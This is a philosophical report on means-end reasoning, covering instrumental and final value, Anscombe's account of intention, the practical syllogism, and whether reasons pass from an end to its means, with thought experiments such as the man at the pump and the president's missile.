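# Means and ends in practical reasoning, and whether a goal limits what is done for its sake

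## Means, ends and four ways an end might limit its means

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, and much of it is about finding means to an end. For example, someone decides to bake a chocolate cake, finds no cocoa in the cupboard, and goes out to get some. She wants the cocoa only because she cannot bake the cake without it. Philosophers call the ability to reason this way instrumental rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person displays it "insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends". Most philosophers consider this ability an indispensable part of practical reason, and some have argued that it is the whole. This report asks whether an end places any limit on what a person does only for its sake.

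### Ends and means

An end is what someone acts for. It may be a further action, such as lighting a room, or a state of affairs, such as the room being lit. A means is an action that helps to bring an end about. In everyday speech the word often refers to tools or money, and in that sense a baker's cocoa is a means. Here it refers to what the baker does with the cocoa, such as fetching it, weighing it and stirring it in. An action with only a chance of helping still counts as a means.

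An action can help achieve an end in three ways. It can cause the end, as putting the tin in a hot oven causes the batter to set. It can form part of the end, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata, or stirring in the cocoa is part of baking a chocolate cake. Or it can meet a precondition, as registering for a conference makes it possible to attend. Fetching cocoa from the shop is also a precondition, because the baking cannot start without it but it is not part of the baking. Raz (2005) gives another example in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*. He can travel to Oxford only if he first stops writing, gets out of his chair and puts on his shoes, but none of these is part of going to Oxford.

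Whether a means counts as a cause or a constituent of its end can depend on how the end is described. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives flicking a switch as a cause of the room's illumination. Raz, who takes the same example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, treats the flicking as a constituent of turning on the light. The two classifications do not conflict, because the end is a state of affairs in the encyclopedia's example and an action in Raz's.

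Ends also form chains. Suppose the baker wants the cake for her daughter's birthday party. Baking is then both the end for which she fetches cocoa and a means to the party. An end that someone pursues because it serves another end is a subgoal or, in writing on AI, an instrumental goal. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes such a chain running from bridle-making through riding to military strategy. He argues that it must stop somewhere, because if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain would go on forever and our desire would be "empty and vain". It stops at a final end, which someone pursues for its own sake.

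Writers on AI call a final end a terminal goal. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in an online reference work, distinguishes terminal from instrumental goals by whether the preference depends on further consequences. People get into a car because they want to be somewhere else, whereas someone who enjoys chocolate can want to eat it for its own sake. The entry also warns that adding up the instrumental values of all the events in a chain risks counting the same value several times. For example, a trip to the shop that makes a good cake possible does not add a second good to that of the cake.

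The baking in this example is an end only in the sense that the trip to the shop serves it. A person can also want something for itself and for what it leads to. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon sorts goods into those we welcome for their own sake, such as harmless pleasures; those we love for themselves and for their consequences, such as sight and health; and those we accept only for their rewards, such as exercise, medical treatment and making money. Aristotle puts honour, pleasure, reason and virtue in the second group. He says we would choose each of them even if nothing came of it, but we also choose them for the sake of happiness. Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, finds no contradiction in this, because activities that are ends in themselves can also be for the sake of happiness (*eudaimonia*) as parts of it.

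This matters when plans change. If the family calls off the party, the baker still has a reason to bake if she enjoys baking, but not if she dislikes it.

### Two distinctions in goodness

People often contrast "instrumental" value with "intrinsic" value. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, argued that this pairing takes one term from each of two distinctions. The first is between valuing a thing for its own sake, as an end, and valuing it for the sake of something else, as people value tools, money and chores. The second is between intrinsically good things, which have their value in themselves, and extrinsically good things, which get their value from another source. How people value a thing does not directly determine where its goodness comes from, or the reverse. On Korsgaard's reading of Kant, people want happiness for its own sake, but it is good only if the happy person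 has a good will.

Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, gives more cases in which the way someone values a thing doesn't match the value it has. Money has only instrumental value, but the miser values it for its own sake. A person has value in herself, but a schemer treats her as a mere means. A child may love a tattered teddy bear for its own sake, though the bear has no value at all.

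Langton also thinks the scheme needs repair. Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage rather than for its own sake, but he does not value it as an instrument, because he is not after its effects. Penicillin was useful for millennia before anyone knew it, so a thing can have instrumental value although nobody values it instrumentally. Langton therefore defines the instrumental by effects and treats it both as one way of having value from elsewhere and as one way of valuing a thing for the sake of something else. Both amendments seem right, although a definition by effects is too narrow for means in general, because a measure of a sonata is not valuable for its effects on the sonata.

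The hardest cases are useful things that people come to want as ends. Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. Its buyers would not swap it for a warmer plastic parka, but nobody would want coats if people did not feel the cold. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, replies that such a coat cannot be good as an end. If it were, this would be partly because it is useful. But it is useful, in the sense that gives it value, only because something else has value. "Because" is transitive, so the coat's goodness would derive from the goodness of something else, whereas goodness as an end does not derive from the goodness of anything else. Tucker suggests that such cases are instead cases of sentimental value.

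The weak point in Tucker's argument is the step from a thing's usefulness to the value of something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) allows that a thing might have value in its own right because it is a means, whatever the worth of the end it serves. If so, Tucker's argument fails for such things. Whether this is possible is hard to say, but we can discuss limits without settling it, because what people do depends on how they value the coat. Someone who wants a coat only to keep out the cold will stop looking once she has the parka, but someone who wants mink as an end will keep looking, and the cold no longer explains how far she goes.

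Many philosophers still use "intrinsic value" for what is good for its own sake, and the Stanford Encyclopedia defends this usage on grounds of tradition. "Final" is the safer word for an end that someone pursues for its own sake, since it leaves open where the goodness comes from.

### Reasons and coherence

The question "What would it be rational for her to do?" can ask either what she has reason to do or what would make her attitudes and actions fit together. (Having a reason to do something does not mean that she ought to do it, since other reasons can outweigh it.) Many writers on the subject accept this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates it with a woman who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of her holds gin, but it holds petrol. If she intends to mix it with tonic and drink it, her intentions and beliefs fit together. But if reasons depend on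 the facts, she has no reason to drink it. Another example is a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. Pressing the button fits with everything he wants, but theories disagree about whether he has reason to press it. A theory that bases reasons on desires implies that he ought to, while one that bases them on what is of value presumably does not.

Raz holds that reasons to take the means come from the value of the end, not from having adopted it. Two of his cases distinguish having a reason to take the means from being irrational for neglecting them. A would-be murderer does not gain a reason to poison his victim by making the killing his goal. Yet if he has that goal and neglects the means, he is irrational in the same way as a decent person who neglects the means to a decent goal. In the second case, Annabel cares only about her career, and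 feeding her two-year-old is not one of her ends, but she still has a reason to buy food for the child. This is an instrumental reason, which is a reason for an action that exists because the action is a means to something there is reason to do.

The murderer who neglects the poison lacks means-end coherence. Someone lacks it when they intend an end, believe that a means is necessary to it, and do not intend the means. Raz imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car, knows that she cannot buy it without making an offer, and cheerfully reports that she will never make one. The person must believe the means is necessary, so a traveller who intends to go to Alaska but refuses to fly is not incoherent if she thinks a ship will also get her there.

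A person can resolve the incoherence by taking the means or by dropping the end. R. Jay Wallace and John Broome conclude from this that coherence constrains combinations of attitudes, and that a person's intention does not by itself create a reason to take the means. Raz agrees with this conclusion, and so denies that intending a murder is enough to create a reason to buy poison, but he thinks their argument fails. If someone has a reason *either* to drop the end *or* to take the means, then taking the means is one way of complying with that reason, so she has a reason to take the means. By that reasoning, the murderer would have a reason to buy the poison. Raz instead holds that the incoherent person's capacity to respond to reasons, as that person perceives them, is malfunctioning.

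### The cocoa and the four limits

Suppose the recipe calls for 50 grams of cocoa, and the baker has a decent but not overwhelming reason to bake, because a friend coming this evening would enjoy the cake. Four things about the trip remain unsettled.

An end might limit the strength of the reasons it gives for its means. If it does, a baker's modest reason to bake a cake cannot become a pressing reason to fetch the cocoa. Philosophers call the passing of a reason from an end to its means transmission, and they disagree about how much passes. The comparison has to leave out reasons for or against the trip that don't come from the cake. As Raz points out, different plans for the same action have their own advantages and drawbacks, so the total case for a plan need not be as strong as the case for the action it serves. The baker may have excellent reason to walk to the shop on a fine afternoon,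 with only some of it coming from the cake. Coherence has no obvious counterpart to this limit, since a person either meets its demand or does not, however little the cake matters.

The limit of amount concerns how much of a means the end requires. Aristotle's remark in the *Politics* that the end is the limit of the means is most naturally read as describing this limit. If a baker needs fifty grams of cocoa for a cake, a second tin adds nothing to that cake. The limit applies to the number of steps as well as the quantity of material. Raz holds that an undefeated reason for an action gives us reason to carry out any one of the plans that would make it possible, "but only one". Once a neighbour has handed over the cocoa, the baker no longer has a reason to go to the shop for it.

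The limit of manner concerns how the baker may get the cocoa. She could buy it, borrow it, or steal it from her neighbour's kitchen. The goal of baking the cake rules out some ways of getting it, such as ordering cocoa that will arrive too late or spending the money she needs for eggs. Theft would still serve that goal, since stolen cocoa bakes as well as any other. If she should not steal it, the reason seems to lie with the neighbour or with other things she cares about. So it is an open question how far an end can itself limit the way it is pursued.

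The last limit is duration. The baker's reason to fetch cocoa lapses when the cake is finished or when the plan can no longer work. Suppose Raz has reason to visit his grandmother on Easter Island today, and therefore to buy a flight ticket. If an air strike grounds the planes, he no longer has reason to buy the ticket, although he still has reason to visit her. People usually adjust to such changes without thinking about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI, observes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that someone who has learned that the shop is out of chocolate will seldom make the drive. But people have to know that the reason has lapsed. If the baker's oven breaks while she is out and nothing else can bake the cake, she no longer has reason to fetch the cocoa. Because she doesn't know this, her attitudes still cohere only if she carries on to the shop.

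An end can set some of these limits without setting others. If someone wants as much cocoa in the house as possible by Saturday, their end sets a date but no amount. If they want there always to be one tin in the cupboard, it sets only the amount. An observer can't easily tell which limits an end has set, because other things can stop a person too. A baker who comes home with one tin may have stopped there because the cake needed no more, or because it was the last one on the shelf.

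## How one action is done for the sake of another

When the baker walks to the shop to get cocoa, the second "to" connects two things she is doing, walking to the shop and getting cocoa. We need to know how they are connected before we can ask whether one limits the other. Most later work begins from the account that the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave in *Intention* (1957), a short book from which the modern philosophy of action largely grew.

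Anscombe began with the question "Why?", which has more than one sense. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, illustrates two of them. Someone who asks why the lights went out wants a cause, such as a blown fuse, while someone who asks why a man suddenly left a lecture wants the man's reason, such as needing more coffee. Anscombe calls an action intentional when it makes sense to ask for the agent's reason. The question still applies if the honest answer is "for no particular reason", but not if it is "I didn't know I was doing that".

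An action can have many true descriptions. A man who is sawing a plank may also be sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. He can know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's, even though sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action. So when we ask "Why?", we are asking about an action under one of its descriptions.

### The man at the pump

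In Anscombe's main example, a man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone else has contaminated the source with a slow poison, whose effects can't be noticed until it is too late to cure them. The people in the house are party chiefs who control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner expects that good men will come to power once the chiefs are dead, and he has told the man at the pump all of this.

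In Anscombe's example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump water, pumps to fill a cistern, and fills the cistern to poison a household. Each answer to "Why is he doing that?" describes what he is already doing, but includes more of the circumstances. Moving his arm counts as pumping because his hand is on the pump handle, and filling the cistern counts as poisoning because the water is poisoned. Anscombe holds that this is one action with four descriptions, which she calls the A–D order. Each later description gives an intention with which he does what the earlier ones describe, so poisoning the household is his intention in moving his arm as well as in filling the cistern.

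Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, compares the descriptions to nested Russian dolls and warns against picturing them as a sequence of separate actions. He cites another of Anscombe's examples, in which someone puts ink on paper, thereby signs their name, thereby joins a petition, and thereby keeps a promise. Once they have signed, nothing more has to happen for the promise to be kept.

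The order of means and ends depends on what the agent believes about how one thing leads to another. If a man does one thing to bring about another, he cannot also believe that the first will prevent the second. He also cannot go upstairs to get a camera that he knows is in the basement. But if he wrongly believes the camera is upstairs, he can climb the stairs for the sake of getting it, although climbing them does not help. A person can therefore act for the sake of an end by doing something that is not a means to it.

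One of the two ways the series of answers can stop is by reaching the end of what the person is doing. Small (2022), in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, ends the series at the poisoning. Millgram extends it to the change of regime but stops before the utopia that is supposed to follow, because the man has no idea how the utopia would come about. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), answers can go on to describe the future rather than what is happening now, and then they express only the intention with which the person acts. Testing whether an answer describes what is happening now can give a different result from testing whether the man knows how the outcome would come about, since he may understand very well how a death next month will bring down a government. On either test, a better government can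 be his end even though he is not yet bringing one about.

The series of "What for?" questions can also end when the man says what is good about the thing he wants, which Anscombe calls giving a desirability characterisation. In her deliberately repellent example, a Nazi says that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. It makes no sense to ask him "What for?" again. Although his answer ends the series, we can still argue that it is a bad one.

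Many true descriptions of the man at the pump never enter the series. Muscles in his arm are contracting, and substances are forming in his nerve fibres. His arm throws a shadow on a rockery, where from one position it looks like a face. The pump clicks in a noticeable rhythm. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching essay that reprints the passage, has the man reply that he did not realise he was contracting those muscles or tapping out a rhythm. But he might well hear the clicking, and it would still fall outside the series, because he does not make the noise in order to pump or pump in order to make the noise. If he worked the handle so as to beat out a tune, the noise would belong to a second series, which starts from the same movement of the arm. (A pumper who knows about the poison but cares only about his wages is a harder case, which belongs with the ethics of side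 effects.)

Speaks doubts that Anscombe's tests can define intentional action, because they require people to know what they are doing without having to observe it. Someone who presses hard to make ten carbon copies may not know whether he is making ten until he checks, but if he succeeds, he has made them intentionally. The objection seems right, but it hardly affects the A–D order, which depends only on the man's own view of what he is doing for the sake of what.

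Within the series, the wider descriptions already constrain the narrower ones. The man moves his arm up and down, not in circles, because that is how the pump works. Once the cistern is full, that end gives him no reason to continue. But filling the cistern gives him no reason to make the clicking louder or softer, unless someone in the house might hear it.

### From "Why?" to "How?"

The series also runs in reverse. How is the man poisoning the household? By filling the cistern. How is he filling it? By pumping, which he does by moving his arm. Ford (2017), in *The Representation of Action*, builds on this observation, which is Anscombe's. Answers to "How?" give ways of doing something, whereas answers to "Why?" give reasons for doing it. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made much the same point when he described practical inference as a teleological explanation "turned upside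 down". (A teleological explanation is one that explains an action by its purpose.)

Ford argues that "Why?" is an observer's question about an action, that "How?" is the agent's, and that the agent's standpoint comes first. Anscombe, by contrast, thought it made no difference which question a theory of action starts from. Ford points out that even when agents explain their own actions, they are portraying themselves as having thought in a certain way, and the portrayal may be false.

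The two directions also differ in how many answers each question may have. Once the man is at the pump, each "Why?" has one answer, which depends on what he is up to. Before he starts, "How?" may have several. He could fill the cistern with buckets, or put poison in the bread. Small quotes Anscombe's remark that having such alternatives is by far the most common situation for anyone with an objective, and that the end does not determine which one the person chooses. Once the action is finished, we can easily assume that the end required a step that only served it.

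Answers to "How?" have to stop at something the agent can simply do, which for most people includes moving an arm. Small takes an example from Ford in which someone knows that cutting the wire to the detonator would disarm a bomb, but cannot tell which wire that is. She cannot use this knowledge until she can recognise the wire. Skill also affects which steps need working out. For example, a ten-knot wind is an opportunity for an expert sailor but an obstacle for a novice.

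### The practical syllogism

Aristotle used the term "practical syllogism" for reasoning from something wanted to an action. In an ordinary syllogism, the premises support a conclusion that someone comes to believe, such as that Socrates is mortal because he is human and all humans are mortal. Anscombe held that the conclusion of a practical syllogism is an action. For example, a farmer reasons, "They have good Jersey cows in the Hereford market, so I'll go there", and goes.

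Anscombe thought that adding "I want a Jersey cow" as a first premise mistakes the form of the farmer's reasoning. We do have to specify the end before we can tell what follows, because the fact that the market has good Jersey cows does not favour going there for everyone. A farmer trying to run the farm into the ground might stay away because the cows are good. But "I want a Jersey cow" does not specify the end. It only adds a fact about the farmer's mind, and that fact can also support different actions, depending on what the farmer is after.

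In a case that Anscombe credits to the philosopher Anselm Müller, someone wants to kill his parents and therefore consults a psychiatrist. His wanting to kill them is one of the facts he reasons from, but his end is to be rid of the trouble. If wanting something were merely a premise, we could not explain why he goes to a psychiatrist instead of a gunsmith.

Small divides the farmer's reasoning into an objective (to buy a Jersey cow), a premise (the market has good ones) and a conclusion (going to the market). These labels are relative, as in any chain of ends. If the main road to Hereford is closed, getting to the market becomes an objective, and the farmer has to find a means of achieving it.

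Hardly anyone thinks all this through before acting, and Anscombe says the syllogism would be absurd as a description of what goes on in people's heads. It sets out an order that is present whenever people act with intentions, the same order she found in the example of the man at the pump. He does not have to rehearse the steps from poisoning to arm movement, but he knows them and could give them if asked.

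An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. For Anscombe, the goodness of the end plays the role in practical reasoning that the truth of the premises plays in theoretical reasoning. On Small's reading, practical reasoning is valid if a good end and true premises would make the conclusion good, and sound if it is valid, the end is good and the premises are true. A murderer can therefore reason validly about poison even if, as Raz holds, his goal gives him no reason to use it. We can use this parallel to decide whether the end's goodness passes to the means, but not how much of it passes.

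In a 1974 essay on von Wright, Anscombe took back part of her earlier account. *Intention* had treated practical reasoning as different in form from reasoning towards a truth. She now wrote that the considerations and the logical relations between them are the same in both, and that the main difference is in what people use them for. In her example, plants will grow spectacularly if they take up certain substances, and they will take them up if the substances are in the soil. A gardener who wants spectacular growth reasons back to putting the substances in the soil, while a scientist who finds them there reasons forward to predict the growth.

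How far Anscombe changed her mind is unclear. In the essay, she still allows practical inference a "form" of its own, if that means only the mood of the sentences and the order of the steps, and she treats the choice of words as "a matter of indifference". Small agrees that its use makes reasoning practical, but he thinks the use affects the form more than Anscombe saw. A gardener needs more than the belief that if she does one thing, another will happen. She has to see the first as a *way* of doing the second, and as a way open to her. This difference between a condition and a means matters for what an end can exclude.

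### Necessary and sufficient means

Von Wright's pattern of practical inference deals with necessary means. Someone intends to bring something about, believes he cannot do so unless he does a certain thing, and so sets himself to do it. If the end *p* cannot come about without *q*, then "if *p*, then *q*" is true, and ordinary logic lets us infer *q* from *p*. If *r* is a sufficient means, the conditional is instead "if *r*, then *p*", which does not let us infer *r* from *p*.

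Yet people mostly choose means that are sufficient but not necessary. A hungry person eats a sandwich, although soup would have done. One could fit this to von Wright's pattern by rewriting the end. Perhaps the person wanted to eat as quickly as possible, and only the sandwich made that possible. Small replies that the person may have picked the sandwich for no particular reason. Even if they chose it because it was more pleasant, they need not have been aiming at the most pleasant meal possible, since they could have chosen a duller and quicker one without giving up any end they had. This reply matters because, if the rewriting were right in general, every ordinary end would implicitly require the best, and nothing merely adequate would satisfy it.

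In a 1966 paper that Small discusses at length, Anthony Kenny tried to supply rules for reasoning about sufficient means. Just as the rules of ordinary logic never lead from truths to a falsehood, Kenny's rules were meant never to lead from a plan that will satisfy our desires to one that won't. He called the property these rules preserve "satisfactoriness". A plan is satisfactory relative to a goal if it secures that goal.

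Kenny's logic reverses the steps of ordinary logic. If A entails B, a person whose goal is B may settle on A as a plan. For example, "I hug Fred" entails "I hug someone", so a person whose goal is to hug someone may settle on hugging Fred. The step can also rely on facts. Suppose a tin in the corner shop holds 100 grams of cocoa. Together with this fact, "I buy the tin" entails "I have at least 50 grams of cocoa", so a baker with that goal may settle on buying the tin. The rules don't require her to buy it, since a neighbour's cocoa would also satisfy the goal.

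Anscombe objected that this logic leaves out necessary means. Turning on the engine is necessary for driving to work but not sufficient, so Kenny's rules don't let a driver infer that step by itself from her goal. Kenny thought this was correct, and Small largely defends him. If the garage door won't open, there is no point in turning on the engine. A driver can infer a necessary step only along with others that together suffice, or at least with a reasonable expectation that she will find the others in time.

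This repair also explains why the man need not aim at the noise of the pump. Suppose he cannot work the pump without making it click. Then the clicking is a necessary condition of his poisoning the household this way. If practical inference led from an end to all its necessary conditions, he would have to aim at the clicking too. But the clicking contributes nothing to the poisoning. Pumping belongs in the plan as a means because it gets the water to the house.

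Anscombe's deeper complaint was that practical reasoning doesn't need a separate logic. The gardener and the scientist rely on the same conditionals but reason through them in opposite directions. By 1989 Kenny agreed that there is one logic, which people use in different patterns of inference.

### Added facts and excessive means

Practical inferences are also defeasible, which means that further facts can defeat them even though the original premises remain true, whereas no further fact about Socrates can defeat the deductive argument that he is mortal. In another of Anscombe's examples, a man reasons that vitamin X is good for all men over 60, that pigs' tripes are full of vitamin X, that he is a man over 60, and that here are some pigs' tripes, so he takes some. Small supposes that the man's end, staying healthy, is good and that everything he believes is true. It still does not follow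 that eating the tripes is a good thing for him to do. He may be a vegetarian or full, tripes are relatively high in cholesterol, and someone else may already have claimed these.

These facts do not all defeat the inference in the same way. The cholesterol counts against eating the tripes because it is bad for the man's health, which is the end he is pursuing. If he has already taken a vitamin X pill today, he may no longer need the tripes for that end. The end itself can explain both of these defeats. But if the dish belongs to someone else, the objection has nothing to do with his health, so we need something else that matters to explain it.

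Even inferences to necessary means are defeasible. *Desires in Practical Reasoning* (2006) argues that we should think of them as steps towards adopting a plan, much as we reason towards an explanation. A plan should satisfy at least some important desires and conflict with as few others as possible. If the baker can make the cake only by spending her rent money on cocoa, the best plan may be to go without the cake. This is consistent with means-end coherence, because she can give up her intention to bake.

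In Kenny's logic, a single goal rules out very little. "I buy a tin of cocoa and paint the kitchen green" entails "I buy a tin of cocoa", so a baker whose goal is to buy a tin may decide to buy it and paint the kitchen green. Kenny accepted this result. He pointed out that the rules do not require her to paint. He added that if there is something wrong with a green kitchen, avoiding one should be among her goals, and the inference then fails. Anscombe thought that a theory that allows arbitrary additions like this must be flawed.

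Following the philosopher Anthony Price, Small explains that adding the painting brings the baker no closer to having the cocoa, so she cannot be painting for the sake of the cocoa. Doing both things is a sufficient condition of doing one of them, but it need not be a means to doing it. This explains the limit on amount. If the baker buys five hundred tins when one is enough, the other 499, like the green paint, are not for the sake of the cake, though the cake gives her no reason not to buy them.

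But Price's point rules out only the parts of a plan that contribute nothing to its goal. Suppose the man at the pump could also fill the cistern by blowing up a dam above the house. The explosion would release the water that fills the cistern, so he would be blowing up the dam for the sake of filling the cistern, and no part of the plan would be idle. If we consider only the goal of a full cistern, blowing up the dam is as satisfactory as pumping. To rule it out, we have to mention something else, such as the people living in the valley, or at least the trouble and the cost of the explosives. So although Kenny's appeal to further goals is an awkward defence of the green kitchen, it gives the right answer about the dam.

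### When a movement has no further purpose

An observer sees someone's movements first and has to work out what they are for. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, studied what people infer when a movement is not an efficient way to achieve any visible goal. They showed American adults short animations of a character called Tim and asked what he intended.

In the first experiment, Tim jumped, slid to one side and back, jumped, slid to the other side and back, and then repeated the first part. All 26 participants who saw him do this among coloured balls and boxes said he was sorting the balls by colour. Of the 102 who saw the same movements in an empty space, 50 gave the movements themselves as the goal, with answers such as "to jump, and then slide". Another 33 named a goal beyond the movements, such as reaching for something high up.

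Schachner and Carey then showed the participants one more step and asked whether they had expected it. The last ball belonged in the box on the left, but Tim would have continued the pattern of movements by going right. Only 2 of the 26 participants who had seen the balls gave answers that fitted the pattern. Among those who had seen the empty space, 36 of the 43 who thought the movements were the goal did, excluding seven who had also named an outside goal. Of the 26 who had inferred only an outside goal, 15 did, which is no better than chance. The participants' answers about Tim's intention therefore matched what they thought he would do next.

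In the second experiment, participants were also asked what Tim was keeping secret, to test whether people describe the movements simply because they have no better answer. None of the 60 participants in the analysis answered that the movements were his secret, and 42 said that they did not know or that he had no secret. In one version of the experiment, Tim was asleep while a machine pushed him along the same path. None of the 30 who saw this took the movements to be his goal, compared with 14 of the 30 who saw him move by himself.

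In the third experiment, Tim held a star and jumped towards a box with a star on it. When he went straight towards the box, none of 30 participants thought jumping was the goal. When he jumped towards it and then away again, 10 of 30 did. Adding more legs to the trip made little difference, with 12, 13 and 10 of 30 giving that answer for three, four and five legs. The rate did not depend on whether Tim ended up where he had started, or on how much he moved. Schachner and Carey conclude that it depends on whether the movement is inefficient. Any movement could be someone's goal, so each particular movement is unlikely in advance to be the goal, and people infer that it is only when a more ordinary goal fails to explain what they see.

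They suggest that this may also explain why children sometimes copy an adult's exact movements. In an earlier study by other researchers, infants watched someone make a toy mouse hop across a table. They copied the hopping more exactly when the mouse stopped at an empty spot than when it went into a toy house. When there was no house, the infants may have taken the hopping itself to be the goal.

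These results suggest that people expect a goal to explain only the movement needed to reach it, and look for another goal when there is extra movement. But they consider other explanations too. In the back-and-forth versions of the third experiment, between 12 and 16 of every 30 participants still named an outside goal, and some thought that Tim was hesitating or teasing the box. People also allow for the habits of the person they are watching. *Beyond rationality* reports experiments in which observers quickly learned an individual's peculiar way of moving and discounted it when judging what that person was trying to do. If the baker always takes the long way round to the shop, a neighbour who knows this can still conclude that she has gone out for cocoa.

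## How much reason passes from an end to its means

If the baker's only reason to go to the shop is that she needs cocoa for the cake, it would be strange for that reason to be stronger than her reason to bake. But it might well be weaker. The shop may have run out, or a neighbour may have cocoa to spare, and philosophers disagree about how such facts affect her reason to go.

### The transmission principles

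The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out six simple principles. They differ in which means they cover and in how much reason passes to them from the end. In each principle, E is an end and M is a means.

| | M is necessary for E | M is sufficient for E |
|---|---|---|
| **Ought** | If you ought to do E, you ought to do M | If you ought to do E, you ought to do M |
| **Strong** | A reason to do E is an equally strong reason to do M | A reason to do E is an equally strong reason to do M |
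| **Weak** | A reason to do E is some reason to do M | A reason to do E is some reason to do M |

The "ought" principle for sufficient means is the easiest to refute. Suppose someone ought to take a job in Alaska, and can fly there or travel free on a merchant ship. Flying is a sufficient means, but the fare is more than he would earn, so it is false that he ought to fly. This case does not refute the strong and weak principles, because he may have a reason to fly even though the fare outweighs it.

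According to Raz's "facilitative principle", an undefeated reason for an action is a reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the plans that would make it possible. A reason is undefeated if no better reason beats it. Suppose Raz can see one of three films today. All three are worth seeing, but A and B are equally good choices and both are better than C. He then has a reason to buy a ticket for A and a reason to buy one for B, but no reason to buy one for C. On this view, a defeated reason for an action gives no reason to take the means to it. In a reply to critics, *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), Raz accepts that "any one" means each one, so the baker starts with both a reason to go to the shop and a reason to ask the neighbour.

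The broadest principle covers every means, including those that are neither necessary nor sufficient. If a person has a final reason (one that is not itself instrumental) to do E, and M is a means for her to do E, then she has a reason to do M. Kiesewetter and Gertken call this principle Liberal Transmission in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, where they reject it.

### Means that nobody should take

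In the main example against Liberal Transmission, the president of a powerful country has a mild headache. He could take a pill or launch a nuclear missile that would immediately kill him and hundreds of thousands of other people. Launching the missile would end the headache, so the principle implies that he has a reason to launch it. In another case, you have promised a friend a surprise for his birthday. You could keep the promise by cutting off your hand and giving it to him, so the principle implies that you have a reason to do that too. Limiting the principle to undefeated reasons and sufficient means does not help, because both examples meet those conditions.

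Necessary means can be just as bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a college that can change its policy only by a unanimous vote, and an old don who resists every change. If killing him is the only way to improve the policy, even the weak principle for necessary means implies that a reformer has some reason to kill him. The "ought" principle may avoid this result, since if the reform requires a murder, it is no longer true that anyone ought to carry out the reform.

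One reply is that such reasons exist but are too weak to be worth mentioning. Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, points out that people usually talk about reasons in order to decide what to do. If someone tells you there is a reason to do something, you assume it is weighty enough to matter, so the claim sounds false when the reason is tiny. Schroeder predicts that the claim will sound less absurd once the speaker says what the reason is, and even less absurd once the speaker adds that it is a very poor one. His example is that you have a reason to eat your car, because it contains your recommended daily allowance of iron.

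Raz uses Schroeder's point to answer the philosopher John Broome, who thinks it obvious that wanting to avoid hunger this afternoon gives you no reason to kill yourself when lunch is on the table. Raz replies that, except in special cases, whether there is a reason for an action does not depend on the reasons against it, and having a better alternative is only a reason against it. He imagines someone whose only reason to stay alive is to water a flower this evening, though the flower will die within two days anyway. In that case, it is less clear that avoiding hunger is no reason at all for suicide.

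Kiesewetter and Gertken give two answers to Schroeder. First, a reason can be massively outweighed without sounding absent. The reasons to save a thousand valuable paintings far outweigh the reason to save one other painting, but it does not sound odd to say that there is a reason to save that one too. Second, speakers can cancel the misleading suggestion by agreeing in advance that "a reason" may refer to something with no real influence on the decision. Even then, Kiesewetter and Gertken find it highly counterintuitive that the president has a reason to launch the missile.

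The paintings do show that a reason can be outweighed without sounding absent. The second answer is less decisive, because Schroeder predicts only that the claim will sound *less* absurd. But the dispute makes little difference to the limit of strength. Even if Schroeder is right, the president's reason to launch is no stronger than the reason to relieve a mild headache, and the deaths outweigh it. The dispute matters more for the limit of manner. If Kiesewetter and Gertken are right, the president's end gives no support to some ways of achieving it, whereas if Schroeder is right, it supports even those, and something else must rule them out.

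A defender of Liberal Transmission could instead build the limit into the end, and say that the president's final reason is to get rid of the pain *in a way that does not needlessly burden anyone*. Kiesewetter and Gertken object that we would have to add such a clause to every final reason, which is artificial and conflicts with the ordinary thought that people have reason simply to avoid pain. The clause would also give the wrong explanation of why the missile is a terrible cure. It is terrible because of the people it would kill, and their deaths would matter just as much if nobody had a headache.

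### A reason to take some means or other

Kiesewetter and Gertken replace Liberal Transmission with four narrower principles. Each starts from a final reason to do E.

- *Necessary means:* there is a reason to do M if M is necessary for E.
- *Best means:* there is a reason to do M if M is a necessary part of *every* optimal sufficient means to E.
- *Optimal means:* there is a reason to do M if M is a necessary part of *an* optimal sufficient means to E.
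- *Generic reason:* there is a reason to take means to E, which need not be a reason for any particular one.

Suppose the baker's best plan is to buy cocoa at the corner shop, which has two identical tins. Going to the shop is part of every optimal plan, so the principle of best means gives her a reason to go. Taking the left-hand tin is part of only one of the two optimal plans, so she has a reason to take that tin only if the principle of optimal means is true. No optimal plan includes going to a shop five miles away, so she has no reason to go there in particular, though she does have reason to get cocoa somehow and going there would be one way to do it.

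They don't define "optimal", but suggest it depends on how effective a means is, how efficiently it uses the person's resources, and how well it fits with her other final reasons. The missile would cure the headache very effectively, but it is a bad means mainly because it fits poorly with the president's other reasons. So on this view too, considerations beyond the end are mainly what rule out terrible means.

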